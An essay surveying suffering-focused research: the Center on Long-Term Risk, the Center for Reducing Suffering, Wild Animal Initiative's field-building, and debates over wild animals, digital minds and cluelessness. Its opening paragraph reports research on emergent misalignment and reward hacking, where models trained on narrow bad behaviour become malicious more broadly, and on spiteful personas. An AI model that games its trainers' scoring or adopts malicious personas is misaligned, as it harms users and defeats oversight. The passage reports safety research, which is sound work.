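One line of research concerns the characters, or "personas", that language models take on. A model trained further on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave maliciously in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the center's staff collaborated on the first paper about this. They later found that it can also result from training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score a task. They led work on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for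 the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general.

Malice matters more to the Center on Long-Term Risk than to most safety researchers, because an indifferent AI causes suffering only as a by-product of other goals, whereas a malicious one might cause it on purpose. In 2025 the Center's staff also studied whether models become spiteful if they train on zero-sum games. By the summer of 2026 they had decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, according to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

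The other line of research is about bargaining. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. Suppose two AIs have a one-in-five chance of a fight in which each would lose 50 units. If they agree in advance to simulate any fight and accept the result, each loses 10 fewer units on average, and neither has to concede anything in the negotiations. If the real fight would have made many minds suffer, those minds benefit too, provided the simulated fighters feel nothing.

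This continues the search for compromise that Tomasik began in 2013, now with AIs as the bargainers. An AI that commits too early to a fixed way of bargaining could rule out such agreements, so the researchers have begun to test whether current models would make commitments of this kind. They published an agenda on the subject in April 2026, but say their "very limited capacity" is holding the work back.

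Magnus Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded a second organization, the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS). It covers both present and far-future suffering and does more philosophy than technical research. CRS (2025) reported seven staff, many part-time, and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) lists the center's plans for the year, including an introductory fellowship on s-risks, more research on suffering-focused ethics, and Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose*, on the personal challenges of trying to reduce suffering.

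### A science of wild animal welfare

The foundation's wild-animal project was called Wild-Animal Suffering Research. EA Forum's *Wild Animal Initiative* dates the project to 2016 and says it was part of Sentience Politics, the foundation's campaign group, for about a year before becoming independent. A second group, Utility Farm, started in 2017. The two merged on 21 January 2019, when Wild Animal Initiative (2019) announced that their work overlapped and they shared values.

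Animal Ethics, which Horta co-founded, had already begun approaching academics. One of its part-time outreach workers, Luke Hecht, had a doctorate in molecular ecology and joined Wild Animal Initiative at its start. In *WAI is starting phase 3 of field building*, he explains that the group set out to create an academic field because nobody knew enough to say whether any particular measure would do more good than harm. Universities already had laboratories, field sites and peer review, and might eventually pay for the research themselves.

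Until about 2023, Wild Animal Initiative mainly asked ecologists and specialists in captive animals to try studying welfare in the wild. It then steered them towards the most numerous animals and the most important causes of suffering. In one project, researchers treat wild mice for intestinal worms to see whether their welfare improves. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* (2025) reports $4.7 million in grants to 72 projects since 2023. Wild Animal Initiative's *13 new research grants awarded* (2026) reports that the group chose 13 more projects from 400 expressions of interest in June 2026. One is a study of how conditions in different parts of a city affect the experiences of brown rats.

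Hecht says that too few of these projects have built on earlier ones, and that most have not yet published results. The group is therefore replacing its grants with four types of grant that lead from one to the next.

| Grant | When researchers can apply |
|---|---|
| Seed | Little is known about the species or its welfare problems |
| Validation | The species is well understood, but nobody has studied its welfare in the wild |
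| Welfare Ecology | Experienced researchers have tested ways to measure the animals' welfare |
| Intervention | Several projects of the previous type have prepared the way |

Wild Animal Initiative's target budget for 2026 is $4.1 million, about 20 times what the Center for Reducing Suffering expected to need. But Open Philanthropy, which once provided more than half of Wild Animal Initiative's income, no longer funds wild-animal welfare, and the organization now depends more on individual donors.

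Rodent contraception is the measure closest to use. Anticoagulant poisons kill rats and mice slowly and painfully, and a contraceptive could limit rodent numbers instead. Unlike vaccination, it would not leave a larger population to starve. However, pilot projects have repeatedly failed to show that existing products work in the field. A commenter objected that the effects on other species, especially soil animals, could be larger than the effects on the rodents. Hecht answers such questions by saying that the discipline must advance a great deal before it can take soil invertebrates into account, and that research and limited interventions should go ahead in the meantime.

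Another commenter complained more harshly that the group had spent millions over seven years and could not point to a single animal it had helped. A former staff member replied that the alternatives are less certain than they look. Ending factory farming, she said, would change how people use land, which could affect billions or even quadrillions of wild animals for better or worse. Without research on those animals, nobody can say how much good a farm-animal charity does overall. She expected to know within about three to five years whether preventing birds from flying into windows is worth promoting, and hoped for a usable rodent contraceptive in five to eight years.

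The reply gives a persuasive reason to study wild animals, but it does not show that this research will settle the question. If the largest effects fall on soil animals, as the first commenter suspected, the answer depends on the animals that scientists are least able to study.

### Digital minds or wild animals?

In 2018 Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, argued on the EA Forum for prioritizing moral circle expansion over AI alignment. Moral circle expansion means persuading people to care about more kinds of beings. It is a form of values spreading, which Tomasik and Christiano had debated in 2013. Anthis's main concern was still digital minds, which he ranked above wild animals. He agreed with Tomasik's colleagues about where most of the stakes lay but disagreed with them about the means.

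If AI makes values permanent, however, advocates gain most by persuading the people who build it, as Tomasik noted in 2013. Moral circle expansion then becomes part of the work on AI, unless broad public opinion influences what those people do.

Saulius Šimčikas came to the subject through Tomasik's articles, and for years considered wild animals by far the most promising cause outside work on the far future. In 2021 his job was to find a cost-effective way to help them within the next few years. *Why I No Longer Prioritize Wild Animal Welfare* (2023) describes the result. The best idea he found was reducing underwater noise. He spent most of his time on it, but still thought many measures for farm animals were better. Most of the wild-animal researchers he consulted agreed that nothing as cost-effective was likely to turn up soon. Changing something and observing the result is much easier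 on farms than in the wild, because farmers control their animals' genes and surroundings. He gave a 20 per cent chance that within ten years someone would find a direct measure for wild animals that beat the next best use of money on farm animals.

He also doubted that governments would do much. The case for helping wild animals depends on fish and insects, which few voters want to pay to help. Supporters might also split once they had to decide how much a short, intense pain matters compared with a long, mild one. He thought digital minds in the far future would be more efficient than animals, could live where animals cannot, and were likely to be far more numerous. He advised optimists to work on preventing extinction and pessimists to consider the suffering of digital minds.

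Šimčikas favored keeping some funding for wild-animal work. He thought the movement was much more likely to succeed with $2 million a year than with nothing, but not much more likely with $8 million than with $2 million. In November 2024 he added a note at the top of the post saying that his views had changed "quite a lot", so the post reflects what he thought in early 2023.

### Would the future be full of wildlife?

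Other writers think the far future is a reason to care more about wild animals. The philosopher Gary David O'Brien (2024) argued that longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, applies to animals at least as well as to humans. Wild vertebrates outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and perhaps a hundred thousand to one. If those proportions last, most of the beings who will ever live will be animals.

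O'Brien was answering the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who held that people who receive help go on to improve the future, while animals do not. O'Brien agreed that a painkiller for a farm animal probably has no lasting effect. But he argued that abolishing factory farms would spare animals for as long as the farms would otherwise have existed, and he thought this might be an unusually good time to change the values that determine whether the farms continue. He also criticised the philosopher Toby Ord for suggesting that people might one day carry Earth's species to other planets to save them from extinction. Tomasik had worried about the same danger in 2009, and O'Brien likewise relied on the claim that most wild animals have bad lives, which he did not defend.

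O'Brien's argument about numbers works if life stays on Earth, or if people die out and leave the animals behind. It is much weaker if Bostrom's estimates are right. Suppose each of the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster had a planet with 10^15 wild vertebrates, the upper figure O'Brien uses. That would make 10^28 animals, compared with 10^38 digital minds. The animals would suffer more in total only if fewer than one digital mind in ten billion suffered as much as a typical wild vertebrate. Adding 10^19 insects per planet, and counting each as much as a vertebrate, raises that threshold to one in a million. Someone who is certain that computers cannot feel would still side with O'Brien, but a 1 per cent chance that they can gives an expected 10^36 digital minds that can feel.

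There is also reason to think people would not fill the galaxies with wildlife even if they could. DanielLC argued on Felicifia in 2011 that they would not waste energy on it. By the same reasoning, effective altruists now argue that a superintelligent AI that does what people want would use its resources for people, their families and their descendants. Many people love nature, but over the past two centuries they have repeatedly given it up for things they wanted more. Natural suffering is also a by-product, whereas people would deliberately design the rest of their world to be enjoyable, so there should be much more happiness than suffering.

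This is a plausible answer for someone who weighs happiness and suffering about equally, but even a small share of a galaxy could contain a great deal of nature. If people kept one planet of wildlife for every million stars in a galaxy of 400 billion, they would have 400,000 Earths full of wild animals. The argument also depends on humans keeping control of the AI, so it does not address an almost aligned AI, which Tomasik had feared might cause more suffering than one with random goals.

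### Tomasik and Šimčikas on smaller populations

Tomasik replied to Šimčikas in the comments on the 2023 post. He thought researchers were overlooking the most important questions, such as how cattle grazing, climate change and crops affect the total number of invertebrates. Most researchers looked for ways to improve animals' lives while keeping populations the same size. He preferred to reduce plant growth, because fewer plants feed fewer mites, springtails and nematodes, which are almost impossible to help in any other way. This would also require less ecological forecasting, since it limits the food that all animals ultimately depend on.

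His suggestions included cutting irrigation subsidies and taxing fertilizer, which environmentalists might support for their own reasons. He said he had thought less about wild animals in recent years partly because he found few people interested in reducing their populations. He also respected existing organizations' efforts to get the subject taken seriously, and wondered whether they would find his insistence on smaller populations counterproductive.

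Šimčikas thought it only about 65 per cent likely that wild animals have bad lives, partly because he gave less weight than Tomasik to short, intense pain. He did not want to work for something that most people would passionately oppose and that he might regret in ten years. He also imagined a farmers' lobby discovering that the campaign against its irrigation subsidies came from effective altruists who worried about tiny invertebrates. But he accepted that he had judged the movement as it was, not as Tomasik wanted it to be, and that some of Tomasik's measures might do no environmental harm.

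They disagreed less about what to do in the near term. Tomasik agreed that people who wanted concrete results soon should plausibly work on things like stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter, and he still felt warmly about the Humane Slaughter Association. He thought philosophical advocacy might help with the far future but was too slow for near-term results, especially for someone who doubted that anyone could predict its long-run effects.

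### Choosing without knowing the long-run effects

Jesse Clifton, executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, came to share those doubts and resigned as director in January 2025. For six years he had considered reducing s-risks the most important thing in the world. He now thought that he and his colleagues were clueless about whether their work reduced or increased suffering overall. The other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. In a statement published with the centre's announcement on the EA Forum (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), Clifton said he would divide his time between the centre and the funder Polaris Ventures, where he would lead grantmaking for animal welfare. He thought animal work was more likely to be justified, but he was not confident that it avoided the same problem.

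His successors took the arguments seriously but continued their work. The beginner's guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk explains how long-term work might still be possible. Some conditions, such as the rule of an AI with fixed goals, could last for a very long time once they begin. If people can tell which of these conditions would lead to more suffering, they need to predict events only until one begins, not for billions of years afterwards. The guide acknowledges that they may not be able to tell. Tomasik's inconclusive comparison of uncontrolled and human-inspired AI illustrates the difficulty.

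In two essays, Vinding asks what people should do if they really are clueless about long-run effects. Someone might give 95 per cent of their credence to a moral theory that counts all consequences for ever, and 5 per cent to one that counts only those people can realistically foresee. If nobody can tell which action has the best consequences over all time, only the second theory can guide that person's choices, so they should follow it despite having much less confidence in it.

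One of his illustrations combines a steadily growing population with a discount on later centuries. About 99 per cent of the value people can influence then falls within the next 700 years, which corresponds to a discount of somewhat under 1 per cent a year. In another, civilization expands in all directions from Earth, and nearly all the value falls within 10,000 years. The first case excludes most of the galaxy and the second excludes other galaxies, but both include Earth's wild animals and AI systems that people may build this century.

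A weakness of Vinding's method is that a theory with only 5 per cent of someone's credence decides everything they do, and the same would be true at 0.1 per cent. Someone who also gave a little credence to the deep ecologists' view that nature is valuable in itself would have a second theory with a clear implication, which is that they should protect the habitats Tomasik wanted to shrink. People using the method must therefore still decide which of the minor theories deserves more weight.

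He offers virtue as another guide. He imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people and who could stop them at once. If the general could get no guidance from a moral theory because the long-run consequences were unknown, most people would think it a mistake to rely on that theory alone. A compassionate person would stop the torture. Similarly, someone who could save either 10 or 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive would show more compassion by saving the 1,000.

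This works best when the victims are in front of the person who can help them. It supports humane slaughter and perhaps replacing rat poison with contraceptives, but it is less useful for judging a pesticide ban or an AI treaty, where even a compassionate person would have to estimate the consequences before knowing what to do.
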